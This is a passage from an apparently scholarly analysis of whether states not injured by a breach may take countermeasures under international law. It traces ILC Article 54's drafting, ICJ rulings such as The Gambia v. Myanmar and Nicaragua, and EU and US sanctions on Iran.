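The European Community's suspension of its meat and textile agreements with Argentina would have fallen under the first permission, because Britain had asked for help. The second permission suited cases like Uganda, where a government was killing its own people and there was no injured state to ask for help. It applied only to gross or systematic breaches, so an isolated human rights violation, which had troubled critics of the 1996 draft, was no longer enough.

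The second permission required states to act in the victims' interest but gave no method for establishing what that interest was. Tams describes the same difficulty with claims under Article 48. A government that persecutes a group often also prevents it from organising politically, so the group may be unable to give or refuse its consent. When the damage is to the marine environment, there is nobody to ask for consent. Sanctions can also hurt the population they are supposed to help, and the draft left each state to judge whether the harm was worth it.

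### What governments said

The General Assembly's Sixth Committee, where governments discuss legal questions, debated the draft from 23 October to 3 November 2000, according to the UN Secretariat's *Topical summary of the discussion held in the Sixth Committee* (2001). Some governments also submitted written comments, which the United Nations published the following March in *State responsibility* (2001).

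Five governments asked for the article's deletion:

- China argued that only an injured state could take countermeasures. It feared "a further pretext for power politics" and thought the article inconsistent with proportionality.
- Cuba said that the second permission went well beyond even the progressive development of international law, the ILC's term for proposing new rules instead of recording existing ones.
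- Mexico saw no support for the article in international law and pointed out that Chapter VII of the UN Charter already dealt with serious breaches.
- Japan thought that the risk of abuse outweighed any benefit. It suggested calling the second permission "innovative" or "revolutionary".
- Israel considered the article unwarranted and potentially destabilising.

The United Kingdom proposed replacing the article with a saving clause, and the United States supported the idea. According to Dawidowicz, between them they called third-party countermeasures "highly destabilizing" and an "inappropriate vehicle" for enforcing fundamental rules. Yet both had taken part in the embargoes and flight bans on which Crawford relied. In 1990 the jurist Sicilianos had explained a similar contradiction by suggesting that Western governments really objected to the concept of international crimes, to which the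 proposed countermeasures were then tied. By 2000 Crawford had removed the term "international crimes", but the objections remained. Governments may have been objecting instead to the category that replaced it, "serious breaches", which several of them also disliked, but this can hardly explain why Britain and the United States resisted the whole article.

On the other side, Spain said plainly that the article was correct. Italy seemed to want it to go further. Chile and Costa Rica accepted that non-injured states could take countermeasures over breaches of obligations *erga omnes*. South Africa, speaking for the Southern African Development Community, also appeared to be in favour. The Netherlands called the article innovative and accepted it. France and Australia asked for improvements or clarification, which implied that they could live with the principle. (France has since rejected collective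 countermeasures in its position on cyberattacks.)

Russia considered it unacceptable for states to take countermeasures at an injured state's request, because the great powers could then "play the role of international policemen". It made an exception only for serious breaches of obligations owed to the international community. Russia thus rejected the first permission and apparently accepted the second, although Crawford reported that other governments objected above all to the second. Russia also criticised the draft's article on serious breaches, so it probably wanted a narrower exception than the draft provided.

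Many other states expressed reservations without giving a direct answer. Botswana, Iran, Iraq and South Korea were worried about abuse by powerful states. Tanzania described countermeasures in general as a threat to small and weak states, although it had joined embargoes against other African governments. Greece called countermeasures "an archaic notion", but it also proposed amending the second permission so that no state could act unilaterally once the Security Council was dealing with the matter. Algeria wanted collective measures to take place within an institution. Germany and Argentina thought that non-injured states should have fewer options than injured ones.

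### Two counts of the same comments

Crawford told the ILC in 2001 that, in governments' view, the article "has no basis in international law and would be destabilising". Tams wrote soon afterwards that it had indeed provoked "considerable irritation". He noted that even governments that had used third-party countermeasures warned that such a controversial article could endanger the whole project, warnings he described as thinly veiled threats.

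In his later work on obligations *erga omnes*, Tams re-examined the governments' comments and concluded that Crawford had misread them. He found that more governments had accepted the right to respond to serious breaches, "expressly or by implication", than had criticised it, and that a majority would have found such an article acceptable. Lawyers who defend the ILC's decision to replace the draft read the same comments as showing that most governments either opposed the article or feared its abuse.

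The two counts differ in how they treat governments whose position was unclear. Of the 38 delegations whose comments bear on the question, seven wanted the article deleted or replaced by a saving clause, and the eight that spoke in favour or suggested improvements can reasonably count as accepting it. The other 23 expressed doubts, asked for safeguards or spoke only about countermeasures in general. There is a majority for the article, as Tams claims, if requests for safeguards count as implied acceptance, but a majority against it if warnings of abuse count as opposition.

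Some governments could belong to both majorities. Slovenia said that third-party countermeasures could be justified in certain circumstances, but that the breadth of the draft invited abuse. Germany's comments are similar. Like Argentina, both governments objected to the article's breadth rather than its principle. Jordan called the concept new but did not oppose it, and Austria questioned only the wording. Adding these five and Russia to the eight supporters gives fourteen, twice as many as the seven that wanted the article removed. Tams therefore seems right that acceptance was more common than rejection.

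But fourteen of 38 is not a majority. To reach one, Tams would need to count delegations whose statements are very hard to classify. Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Denmark (for the Nordic states) discussed countermeasures without directly addressing the draft article. India wanted to leave countermeasures out of the text, but seemed open to new law on obligations owed to all. Poland saw both a trend toward third-party countermeasures and important opposition to them. Group statements are also hard to count. South Africa spoke for an organisation of fourteen states, but two of them, Botswana and Tanzania, voiced their fears separately. It is unclear whether to count this as fourteen votes in favour, twelve or one.

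The count of opposing governments has the same weakness. A government that fears abuse of a power may want it regulated without denying that it exists. Several of the most hostile comments, such as Tanzania's, were also directed at countermeasures by injured states, which are lawful under customary law. Those comments are therefore weak evidence of governments' views on third-party countermeasures in particular.

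Governments were asked whether the ILC should include the article, and they could agree to that without believing that the right already existed. Even a clear majority for the draft would therefore have been limited evidence of existing law. The Netherlands, Argentina and Jordan all regarded the rule as new. Their comments are evidence that governments were open to it, but also that it was not yet customary law in 2000.

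### Brownlie's objection

Ian Brownlie, a British lawyer in the ILC, made the sharpest attack on Article 54. He said that it was neither existing law nor a possible development of it, because practice was "inconsistent in the extreme" and there was no evidence of *opinio juris*. In his view, the article was really about sanctions and was incompatible with the UN Charter. He suggested that it might need a new category, *lex horrenda*, alongside *lex lata* (the law as it is) and *lex ferenda* (the law as it should be). Other critics in the ILC spoke of vigilantism and mob justice.

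Brownlie's complaint about practice is the stronger half of his objection, as the flight bans and embargoes illustrate. Dawidowicz cites Brownlie's own observation that the ICJ tends to presume *opinio juris* when states' conduct is uniform. That observation is consistent with Brownlie's complaint, because he allowed the inference only from uniform conduct and did not think the practice behind Article 54 was uniform.

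The argument from the Charter is less convincing. Critics feared that third-party countermeasures would encroach on the Security Council's powers under Chapter VII. Dawidowicz replies that the Council's task is to keep the peace, not to enforce the law. A government can commit grave violations without the Council finding a threat to peace, and then there is no Council action to encroach on. A conflict could arise if the Council had chosen particular sanctions and some states wanted to go further. Greece's amendment addressed such situations, and the ILC could have adopted it without abandoning the article.

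### What "lawful measures" leaves undecided

Crawford had committed himself to finishing the articles in 2001. With that deadline approaching, the ILC took up the British suggestion. It adopted the present Article 54 only in the last weeks of its work. The differences from the draft go well beyond the change from "countermeasures" to "lawful measures":

| | Draft of 2000 | Final text of 2001 |
|---|---|---|
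| Heading | "Countermeasures by States other than the injured State" | "Measures taken by States other than an injured State" |
| Legal effect | Permits countermeasures | Leaves any existing right to take "lawful measures" unaffected |
| Breaches covered when no injured state has asked for help | Serious breaches of obligations owed to the international community | Any breach covered by Article 48, including breaches of obligations owed only to the parties to a treaty |
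| Conditions | Those that apply to injured states | None stated |

The final text is broader than the draft in one respect. Parties to a regional human rights treaty, for example, owe many of its obligations only to each other. Under the draft, if one party breached such an obligation, another could have taken countermeasures at the request of an injured state. It could have acted on its own initiative only if the breach also violated an essential obligation owed to the whole international community. The final text mentions both kinds of obligation without distinguishing between them and does not require the breach to be serious. It gives treaty parties no right to take countermeasures, but it does not imply that their position is weaker than that of states responding to genocide.

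When the ILC withdrew the permission, it also withdrew the draft's conditions, which would have subjected non-injured states to the rules on proportionality, prior notice and termination. The International Law Commission (2001) states in its commentary that the final chapter "does not purport to regulate" countermeasures by these states. If customary law allows them, it must also supply the limits. This was an odd result, because many governments had asked for more safeguards in 2000 and the final text contained none for these countermeasures.

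Even if non-injured states may take countermeasures, the final text leaves open whether the breach must be serious, whether they need a request from the injured state, if there is one, and which conditions they must observe. The commentary calls the law in 2001 "uncertain" and notes that the practice involved only a few states. A July 2001 version adds that the practice is unclear "and may be explained in other ways". These statements do not amount to a finding that such countermeasures are unlawful.

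Articles 49 to 53 refer only to injured states, so without the saving clause in Article 54 a court could easily have inferred that no other state may take countermeasures. The clause blocks that inference. This would explain why Mexico rejected the British compromise and insisted on deletion, even though neither solution would have given non-injured states any new right. Tams was disappointed and thought the final article clarified so little that the ILC "might as well" have left it out, but his criticism underrates the clause's effect.

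Japan, one of the draft's severest critics, had also asked for the earlier article to be deleted. In the Sixth Committee in 2001, according to the United Nations, its representative welcomed the removal and noted that the new clause did not exclude a future role for non-injured states. Japan thus understood that Article 54 had postponed the question.

### The articles since 2001

The Institut de droit international, a private association of international lawyers, soon took a different view in a resolution on obligations *erga omnes*, adopted at its 2005 session in Kraków. If a grave breach is widely acknowledged, the resolution allows every state to which the obligation is owed to take non-forcible countermeasures, under conditions analogous to those for a specially affected state. This closely resembles the second permission in the 2000 draft but extends it in an important way, because the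 Institut defines obligations *erga omnes* to include those owed to all the parties to a multilateral treaty in view of their common values.

The resolution has some authority as the view of distinguished specialists. But the Institut's members do not represent governments, and its resolutions are neither state practice nor *opinio juris*. Dawidowicz believes that the Institut, like him, must have found more practice than the ILC had recognised. If so, it was relying on the same ambiguous embargoes and asset freezes, and its endorsement does not clarify their legal basis.

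Governments could settle the matter by turning the ILC Articles into a treaty. The General Assembly commended the articles to governments in 2001, 2004, 2007 and 2010, but each time it put off deciding on their future form (United Nations, *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2012).

In October and November 2025, a Sixth Committee working group met three times to reconsider whether the International Law Commission's articles should become a convention. Supporters argued that a convention would increase legal certainty, and several wanted to add dispute settlement and other safeguards against abuse. Opponents feared that negotiations would reopen rules that courts and governments already accept. Thornton (2025), speaking for the United States in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, said that certain articles, which the statement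 does not name, go beyond customary law and that it would be better to wait and see how practice develops.

The General Assembly again postponed the decision. It adopted resolution 80/159 on 15 December 2025, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly*. The resolution once more commends the articles to governments and invites further comments. It also encourages states to mark the articles' twenty-fifth anniversary during the session that began in September 2026. The Assembly will next consider a convention in 2028, when a working group is to meet on four consecutive days "with a view to taking a decision". The Assembly had set the same aim for 2025.

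A convention would not necessarily settle whether a non-injured state may take countermeasures, the question Article 54 left open. One proposal in 2025 was to turn the articles into a treaty exactly as the ILC adopted them, to preserve their compromises. Article 54 would then bind the parties as a saving clause, and they would still have to look to customary law for the answer.

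## The International Court of Justice on who may sue and who may retaliate

The ICJ could settle what Article 54 left open, but its main statement on third-party countermeasures is a short passage in a 1986 judgment, and lawyers disagree about its scope. The Court has been much clearer about who may sue. In 1966 it dismissed the claims of two states that had suffered no injury of their own. Since 2012 it has let states sue over torture and genocide without showing any injury. Some supporters of third-party countermeasures argue that a state that may sue should also be allowed to retaliate.

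### From South West Africa to Senegal

After the First World War, South Africa received South West Africa, now Namibia, under a League of Nations mandate that obliged it to promote the inhabitants' welfare. It later introduced apartheid there. Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, sued South Africa in 1960. They claimed no harm to themselves or their nationals and relied on a clause in the mandate that let League members take disputes with South Africa to court.

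In 1966 the judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the case against Ethiopia and Liberia. The Court held that South Africa had owed its duties toward the inhabitants to the League as an institution. A member state could sue over its own interests, such as its missionaries' freedom to work in the territory, but not over the treatment of the population. The claimants were in effect asking for an *actio popularis*, a right of any member of a community to sue in the public interest, and the Court found no such right in international law. Under its reasoning, no one could sue before the ICJ on the inhabitants' behalf, because the League had dissolved in 1946 and only states can be parties there.

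The Court took a different position four years later in *Barcelona Traction*, although the case did not require it. Belgium had sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company that Spanish courts had declared bankrupt. The Court dismissed the claim because any injury was to the company, so only Canada could have sued. But it distinguished such claims from those based on obligations toward the international community as a whole. Mateus's *Clarifying Jus Cogens, Erga Omnes and the Place of Third-party Countermeasures* quotes the Court as saying that all states have "a legal interest in their protection".

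Lawyers trace the concept of obligations *erga omnes* to this passage, but it was a dictum, a remark that the decision did not depend on. The Court did not explain what a state with such an interest could do about a breach. Later in the judgment, it observed that universal human rights treaties do not entitle states to protect victims regardless of their nationality. In *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress*, Kress (2022) considers this observation badly worded and takes it to refer only to the limited access to courts under those treaties.

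In *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012), the Court first let a state sue on the basis of an interest shared by all parties to a treaty. Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, had lived in Senegal since losing power in 1990. Victims of his regime, some of them Belgian nationals, filed complaints in Belgium, which asked Senegal to extradite him. The Convention against Torture obliges a party either to extradite a suspected torturer on its territory or to submit the case for prosecution, and Senegal had done neither. Belgium argued that it had a special interest, but the Court did not decide this because the common interest of all parties in compliance was enough to let Belgium sue. Senegal later set up a special court with the African Union, which convicted Habré in 2016.

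### The Gambia's case against Myanmar

Belgium's connection to some of the victims left room to argue that the 2012 ruling did not apply to a state with no connection at all. The Gambia was such a state when it sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention in 2019 over the army's campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. It was the first case brought under the convention by a non-injured state, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*.

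Myanmar objected that only an injured state could sue, and that The Gambia could not claim on behalf of people who were not its nationals. It also argued that the natural claimant was Bangladesh, which had taken in large numbers of refugees. Bangladesh could not sue because it had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation to Article IX, the clause that gives the ICJ jurisdiction. Myanmar argued that this reservation also barred less affected states from suing.

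The International Court of Justice (2022) rejected these objections by fifteen votes to one. Because all parties share an interest in preventing and punishing genocide, any of them may sue another for a breach. The Court reasoned that if the claimant needed a special interest, often no state could sue. The nationality rule applies when a state protects its own citizens abroad, but the victims of genocide are often nationals of the state that commits it. Bangladesh's position did not affect the rights of the other parties.

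The Gambia had described itself as an injured state, on the theory that a breach of an obligation *erga omnes partes* injures every party. If the Court had accepted this as the meaning of "injured state" in the ILC Articles, every party could have claimed the ordinary right to take countermeasures. The Court saw no need to decide whether "injured" was the right term. Kress, whom Myanmar had appointed to the bench for the case, wrote that The Gambia was a non-injured state in the ILC's sense. He doubted that even Bangladesh was injured, because the convention protects human groups and not the interests of neighbouring states. On his view, no state is injured when a government commits genocide against its own population.

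On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, as Amos reported in *The Court Finally Said the Word* (2026). The Court ordered Myanmar to let refugees return safely, investigate and punish those responsible, and pay compensation in an amount still to be set. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the judges considered The Gambia's standing to request remedies separately from its standing to sue, which they had settled in 2022.

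According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), the Court had never before ordered reparation at the request of a non-injured state. The ILC had acknowledged that Article 48 went beyond existing law in allowing such claims, and Myanmar argued that there was hardly any practice to support them. The Court granted a remedy despite very little practice, which could encourage supporters of third-party countermeasures. But Article 48 expressly allows non-injured states to demand reparation for victims, while Article 54 says only that the ILC Articles do not prejudice "lawful measures".

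The Court refused The Gambia's request for an order giving all Rohingya citizenship, which it considered beyond what was appropriate. The compensation phase raises again the problem of consent that troubled the drafters of Article 54. Bajpai (2026), in *Standing Is Not Representation*, asks who will speak for the Rohingya in that phase, since a state can have standing to claim for people without being their representative.

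### What the Court said about third states in 1986

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting the contras, rebels fighting its Sandinista government. American agents had also mined Nicaraguan harbours and attacked ports and oil installations. The United States replied that it was defending Nicaragua's neighbours, and accused Nicaragua of arming rebels in El Salvador and raiding Honduras and Costa Rica. After the Court accepted jurisdiction, the United States withdrew from the case, and the judges decided the merits without it.

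In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice rejected the United States' defence of collective self-defence because it requires an armed attack, and supplying weapons to rebels is not one. The Court then asked whether wrongs short of an armed attack could have justified the American conduct as a countermeasure. It held that Nicaragua's alleged acts could have justified only proportionate countermeasures by the victims, El Salvador, Honduras or Costa Rica. Those acts gave the United States, as a third state, no justification for countermeasures of its own, and "particularly" none for intervening by force.

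On one reading, the Court barred all countermeasures by non-injured states. It denied the United States any countermeasures, and the word "particularly" presents force as the worst example of something already unlawful. If the judges had meant only forcible measures, they could have left out the first half of the sentence.

The other reading relies on how the Court introduced the question. The Court said it would consider primarily the use of force, because the dispute concerned force, and would decide only points essential to the case. A ruling on peaceful countermeasures would then be a dictum. Charney (1989), in *Third State Remedies in International Law*, goes further and finds that the Court allowed for a possible right of third states to take countermeasures in some circumstances. That is hard to reconcile with the sentence about the United States, which leaves room for such a right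 only if the sentence applies solely to countermeasures involving force.

The Court's treatment of the American trade embargo does not settle whether third-party countermeasures are lawful. The United States had banned trade with Nicaragua in May 1985, and the judges held that this broke a 1956 friendship treaty. The embargo was a peaceful measure by a state that claimed to be acting for others, so the Court could have considered whether it was a lawful countermeasure, but it considered only the treaty's security exception and found that it did not apply. If third-party countermeasures had been an established defence, one might expect the judges to have mentioned it, but the United States was not in court to raise it.

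The wording of the 1986 judgment favours a general bar on countermeasures by non-injured states, but it is not conclusive. The ILC knew of the judgment in 2001 and still called the law on such measures uncertain, which would be odd if the Court had already excluded them. Customary law may also have changed since 1986.

Kress distinguishes obligations whose breach always has a victim state, such as the ban on force, from those that protect people independently of any state's individual interest, such as the ban on genocide. Nicaragua was accused of breaching obligations of the first kind, so the Court could reserve countermeasures to the alleged victims, El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica, which were able to respond. If the same rule applied to a government that massacred its own people, there might be nobody who could take countermeasures. The 1986 passage is therefore stronger authority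 against countermeasures in support of an injured state than against countermeasures in response to genocide.

### Does a right to sue imply a right to retaliate?

The best argument for the inference starts from the limits of the Court's jurisdiction. The Gambia could sue only because Myanmar had accepted Article IX of the Genocide Convention. A state can exclude that article when it joins the convention, as Bangladesh did. The Court must then dismiss a case against that state, however serious the accusation. In May 2025 the Court removed Sudan's genocide case against the United Arab Emirates from its list because the Emirates had excluded Article IX.

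The Court had already applied the same principle in *East Timor* (1995). Portugal sued Australia over its treaty with Indonesia, which had occupied East Timor, to divide the seabed resources off the territory. As Mateus recounts, the Court accepted that the right of peoples to self-determination is owed to all states. But it could not decide the case without judging the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented to its jurisdiction. A right to sue over obligations owed to all states can therefore be of little practical use.

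The Security Council cannot be relied on to act when the Court is unavailable. Dawidowicz cites Cambodia, Burma and Zimbabwe as examples of serious breaches against which the Council took no enforcement action. He quotes a view from the ILC that leaving such breaches to the UN "bordered on cynicism". If the law gives every state an interest in stopping genocide but no means to act on it when the Court and the Council are both unavailable, that interest seems to have no practical value.

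But the need for a remedy does not prove that the law provides one. *East Timor* also supports the view that non-injured states may not take countermeasures, since the importance of the obligation did not exempt Portugal from the rule that the Court needs a state's consent to judge its conduct. Similarly, a shared interest in an obligation need not release states from their treaties with the violator. Myanmar had consented in advance to judicial proceedings under the Genocide Convention, but not to other states breaching their obligations to it.

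Myanmar had argued that the *Barcelona Traction* dictum gave non-injured states no right to sue or to take countermeasures. Kress replied that the two should not be treated alike, since adjudication and coercion differ significantly, and that countermeasures were not before the Court. The 2022 judgment is therefore not a precedent for countermeasures by non-injured states. The Court's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change and Iran's cases against the United States and Canada raise related questions, but a finding on standing alone would not answer them.

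The main difference is that a judge tests the accusation before anyone has to comply with a final judgment. The Gambia took seven years to prove its case and did not win on every point. According to an unofficial guide to the judgment, *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the Court found by fourteen votes to one that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. Earlier claimants did worse. In 2007 the Court held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but had not committed it, and in 2015 it rejected the genocide claims Croatia and Serbia had brought against each other.

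A state that had taken countermeasures based on the rejected accusations would have risked breaking the law itself, because a sincere but mistaken belief is no excuse. The risk would have been smaller if it had accused the target of something easier to prove. According to the unofficial guide, the six dissenters in the Myanmar case accepted that the army had seriously violated human rights, but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could also reasonably explain its conduct. They disagreed with the majority about genocide, so a response to the other violations would not have depended on how that disagreement was resolved.

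The objection that nobody checks a self-appointed enforcer also applies to injured states. They too decide for themselves whether they are victims, and the law lets them take countermeasures before any judge has heard the dispute. Extending this power to non-injured states is more dangerous, however, because there are so many of them. The Genocide Convention has more than 150 parties, and each could judge its own accusation and choose its own response.

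The target can sometimes sue the enforcing state afterwards, as Nicaragua sued the United States. But this also requires consent to the Court's jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1985, while the case was pending. Supporters cite gaps in jurisdiction as a reason to allow third-party countermeasures, but those gaps would often prevent the target from challenging the countermeasures in court.

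A compromise would be to allow such countermeasures only after a court has found a breach. Myanmar's government called the 2026 ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). If it does not comply, The Gambia can turn to the Security Council, which may order measures to enforce an ICJ judgment, but any permanent member can veto them. The United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with the 1986 judgment. Other states could then use countermeasures to put pressure on Myanmar without relying on their own assessment of the evidence, although they would still have to judge what was proportionate.

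EJIL: Talk!'s *Two Weeks in Review* (2026) describes related proposals by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the parent organisation of the European Court of Human Rights. The proposals would enforce the court's unpaid awards against Russia, which exceed €3.3 billion. One would use Russian state assets, but it remains unresolved whether the immunity of state property permits this.

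Requiring a judgment first would answer the objection about unchecked accusations, but states could then take countermeasures only against a violator that had accepted a court's jurisdiction, and only after years of litigation. They would have no such remedy against a government that had refused to let any court hear the case, which is when the argument for third-party countermeasures is most persuasive.

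## Sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme

Inspectors, like courts, can test an accusation before other states act on it. Inspectors under an arms-control treaty established that Iran was in breach, and the Security Council responded with binding sanctions. The EU and the United States then added sanctions that the Council had not ordered, so any of these that broke an obligation to Iran needed a separate justification.

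### What the treaties provide for a breach

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) allows only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to have nuclear weapons. Every other party promises not to acquire them and accepts safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The NPT sets no penalties, creates no body to rule on breaches and does not specify what the parties may do to a violator.

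The IAEA's statute provides some means of enforcement. Under Article XII, inspectors report a breach of safeguards to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not comply, the Board can curtail the agency's assistance and demand the return of material and equipment supplied through it. The agency can also suspend the state's membership rights. A government that has built its own enrichment plants would lose little from these measures, so serious pressure has to come from the Security Council or from individual states.

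The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes further. Its Article XII lets the conference of all parties restrict a violator's rights under the treaty. If a prohibited activity could seriously damage the convention's purpose, the conference may "recommend collective measures to States Parties in conformity with international law". It must bring particularly grave cases to the Security Council, but it can recommend measures without waiting for the Council.

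The phrase "in conformity with international law" leaves much the same doubt as "lawful measures" in Article 54. On a cautious reading, the conference can recommend only what states may already do, such as retorsion. One could also argue that the violator accepted the clause when it joined, and so consented to measures that would otherwise breach its rights. This is plausible for rights under the convention itself, but it is a stretch to read the clause as consent to suspending an unrelated air or investment treaty.

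The parties have used both powers against Syria. In April 2021, the parties suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office after investigators found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. In November 2023, they recommended that members stop transferring certain chemicals, equipment and technology to Syria. States seldom owe each other such exports, so the recommendation did not test whether Article XII can excuse a breach.

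### The Security Council's sanctions, 2006 to 2010

In September 2005 the IAEA Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to report nuclear work over many years. It reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council then adopted six resolutions, five of which added new demands or sanctions:

| Resolution | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1696 (July 2006) | Demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment |
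| 1737 (December 2006) | Banned the supply of sensitive nuclear and missile goods and froze the assets of listed people and companies |
| 1747 (March 2007) | Banned Iranian arms exports and lengthened the list |
| 1803 (March 2008) | Banned some listed officials from travelling and widened the controls on dual-use goods |
| 1929 (June 2010) | Banned sales of heavy weapons to Iran and its work on missiles able to carry nuclear warheads |

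The Security Council's orders changed the legal position of both Iran and its trading partners. The NPT recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Iran maintained that this included enrichment. Once the Council had ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, Iran breached the UN Charter by continuing, whether or not enrichment also violated the NPT.

The Security Council did not require states to stop buying Iranian oil or to freeze the assets of Iran's central bank. In the preamble to Resolution 1929, it only noted a potential connection between Iran's energy revenue and its nuclear programme, and recalled the need for vigilance over the central bank's transactions.

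### What the European Union added in 2012

The EU had gone beyond the UN list before. According to *EU Sanctions Against Iran*, Iran was the first country against which the EU developed sanctions over weapons of mass destruction, and in 2010 the EU moved from targeted to "comprehensive" measures that affected the whole country. On 23 January 2012 it banned imports of Iranian crude oil and petroleum products, and related transport, finance and insurance. Buyers could perform existing contracts until 1 July, according to the Council of the EU's announcement, reprinted by eTurboNews. The EU also froze the Iranian central bank's assets in Europe, with exceptions for legitimate trade.

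The oil embargo was the more costly measure for Iran, but it was probably retorsion. Iran was not a member of the WTO and had no trade agreement with the EU. The ICJ had held in *Nicaragua v. United States* that a state may end trade when it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it to continue. Existing oil contracts were commercial agreements, so stopping them would not by itself have broken international law. Some member states may have had bilateral treaties with Iran that protected part of the affected trade or investment, and for those states the embargo could have been more than retorsion.

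The central bank freeze is harder to classify as retorsion because a foreign central bank's property enjoys immunity, although lawyers disagree about whether that immunity covers a freeze by a government rather than a court. The freeze also raised a question under the Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which forbid members, then including Iran and all EU states, to restrict payments for current transactions without the Fund's approval. Under a 1952 IMF decision, a member that notifies the Fund of restrictions imposed for security reasons can assume the Fund has no objection unless the Fund says otherwise within thirty days. A state that uses this procedure does not need to invoke countermeasures to justify the payment restrictions.

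In 2010 the EU closed its airports to Iranian cargo flights, a measure that resembles the flight bans on Poland and Yugoslavia more closely than the 2012 embargo does. If a member state's air agreement with Iran covered those flights and had no applicable exception, the ban breached that agreement. This minor restriction is therefore stronger evidence of countermeasures than the embargo, which attracted the most attention in 2012.

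### Were the EU states injured?

Iran's conduct did not specially affect any EU state. EU states could count as injured only if the duties Iran broke were interdependent, like those in a disarmament treaty. Non-proliferation duties are partly interdependent, because Germany, for example, renounces nuclear weapons on the understanding that others do too. The case is weaker for France and Britain, since the NPT lets them keep their weapons whatever Iran does.

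It is also uncertain whether Iran's breaches changed the other parties' position radically enough to injure them all. The IAEA had found years of undeclared nuclear work and poor cooperation, but it had not found that Iran had built a weapon. The ILC's commentary does little to resolve this, because it mentions nuclear-weapon-free zones as an example of both interdependent obligations and obligations that protect a collective interest.

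If the EU states were injured, they could take ordinary countermeasures, so the freeze is not a precedent for countermeasures by non-injured states. If they had only a shared interest in Iran's compliance, the freeze could support a right of non-injured states to take countermeasures, provided that it broke one of the EU states' obligations and they believed the law allowed them to break it.

The EU did not publicly choose between these positions. The Council of the European Union's *The European Union and Iran* (2012) attributed the UN resolutions partly to Iran's "continued refusal to comply with its international obligations" and described the EU's own sanctions as additions to the UN's. In *Speech on Iran and its nuclear programme* (2012), Ashton, the EU's foreign policy chief, called the programme a very serious concern for the EU and "the international community as a whole". The ILC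 uses the same words for those to whom obligations *erga omnes* are owed, but Ashton used them only to describe who was worried.

A countermeasure must aim to induce compliance, and the EU's stated purposes also fit that requirement only in part. Ashton spoke of keeping up the pressure on the Iranian authorities, which is consistent with that aim. But the EU announced in January that the measures targeted the programme's sources of finance, and a government may want to cut off that money even if it does not expect Iran to change its conduct.

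Iran's central bank challenged its listing before the EU's General Court. The court annulled an initial listing in 2014 because the Council of the EU had not given adequate reasons, but upheld a later one in 2015. These rulings concerned the bank's rights under EU law and did not establish that EU states could break obligations to Iran because of its nuclear programme.

### May states go further than the Security Council?

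Opponents of additional sanctions argue that the Security Council should decide how strong the response is. Resolution 1929 was a compromise that Russia and China could accept, and it spared the oil trade. If other states then impose an oil embargo under national law, they get a measure they could not negotiate in the Council, and permanent members have less reason to agree to limited sanctions next time. Additional measures by many governments also make it harder to keep the combined effect proportionate.

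The opposite answer is that UN sanctions set a minimum, which states may exceed. The Charter gives the Council "primary" responsibility for peace, not exclusive responsibility, and none of the resolutions on Iran prohibited further peaceful measures. Resolution 1929 stressed that nothing in it compelled states to exceed its scope. This does not forbid them to do so, although it can be read as a warning against going further. Dawidowicz's distinction between keeping the peace and enforcing the law also supports this answer, since a state may have a legal claim against Iran that the Council's sanctions do not satisfy.

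The second answer is more convincing for retorsion. A state that is free to stop buying oil remains free to do so after the Council imposes narrower sanctions, unless the Council orders it to keep buying. But the lack of a Council prohibition does not excuse a measure that breaches a treaty or violates an immunity. No Council decision obliged EU states to freeze the Iranian central bank's assets, so they still needed a security exception, a right to take countermeasures or some other legal ground.

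The IAEA and the Security Council had both examined Iran's conduct, so a state that took countermeasures against Iran was not relying only on its own accusation. Their findings could make a countermeasure easier to defend by helping to prove the breach, but they could not establish that a particular state was entitled to respond to it.

### The defence the United States chose

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal, and in January 2016 the EU lifted its oil embargo and its freeze on the Iranian central bank's assets. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran sued the United States at the ICJ that July.

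Iran relied on the 1955 Treaty of Amity, a Shah-era treaty that protected freedom of commerce and limited restrictions on payments. The treaty was still in force, so the renewed sanctions were hard to classify as retorsion. The United States invoked Article XX, which exempts measures relating to nuclear materials and measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests". It did not claim that an Iranian breach entitled it to take countermeasures.

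Relying on the exception made sense for a defendant, because a measure covered by it needs no further justification. A countermeasure would have required proof of an earlier Iranian breach, which was difficult while the IAEA was confirming that Iran observed the deal's limits. The defendant's silence about countermeasures is therefore weak evidence that it thought them unlawful, but that silence also means the case provides no *opinio juris* in their favour.

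In October 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to remove obstacles to exports to Iran of medicine, food and goods needed for the safety of civil aviation. The United States then announced that it was leaving the 1955 Treaty of Amity, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran to Open UN Fight to Free Billions Frozen in US* recounts. Its withdrawal took effect a year later and did not end the pending case. In *Alleged Violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity* (2021), the Court rejected the American objections to its jurisdiction and left the security exception to be argued on the merits. The Court does not appear to have ruled on the merits by late 2026.

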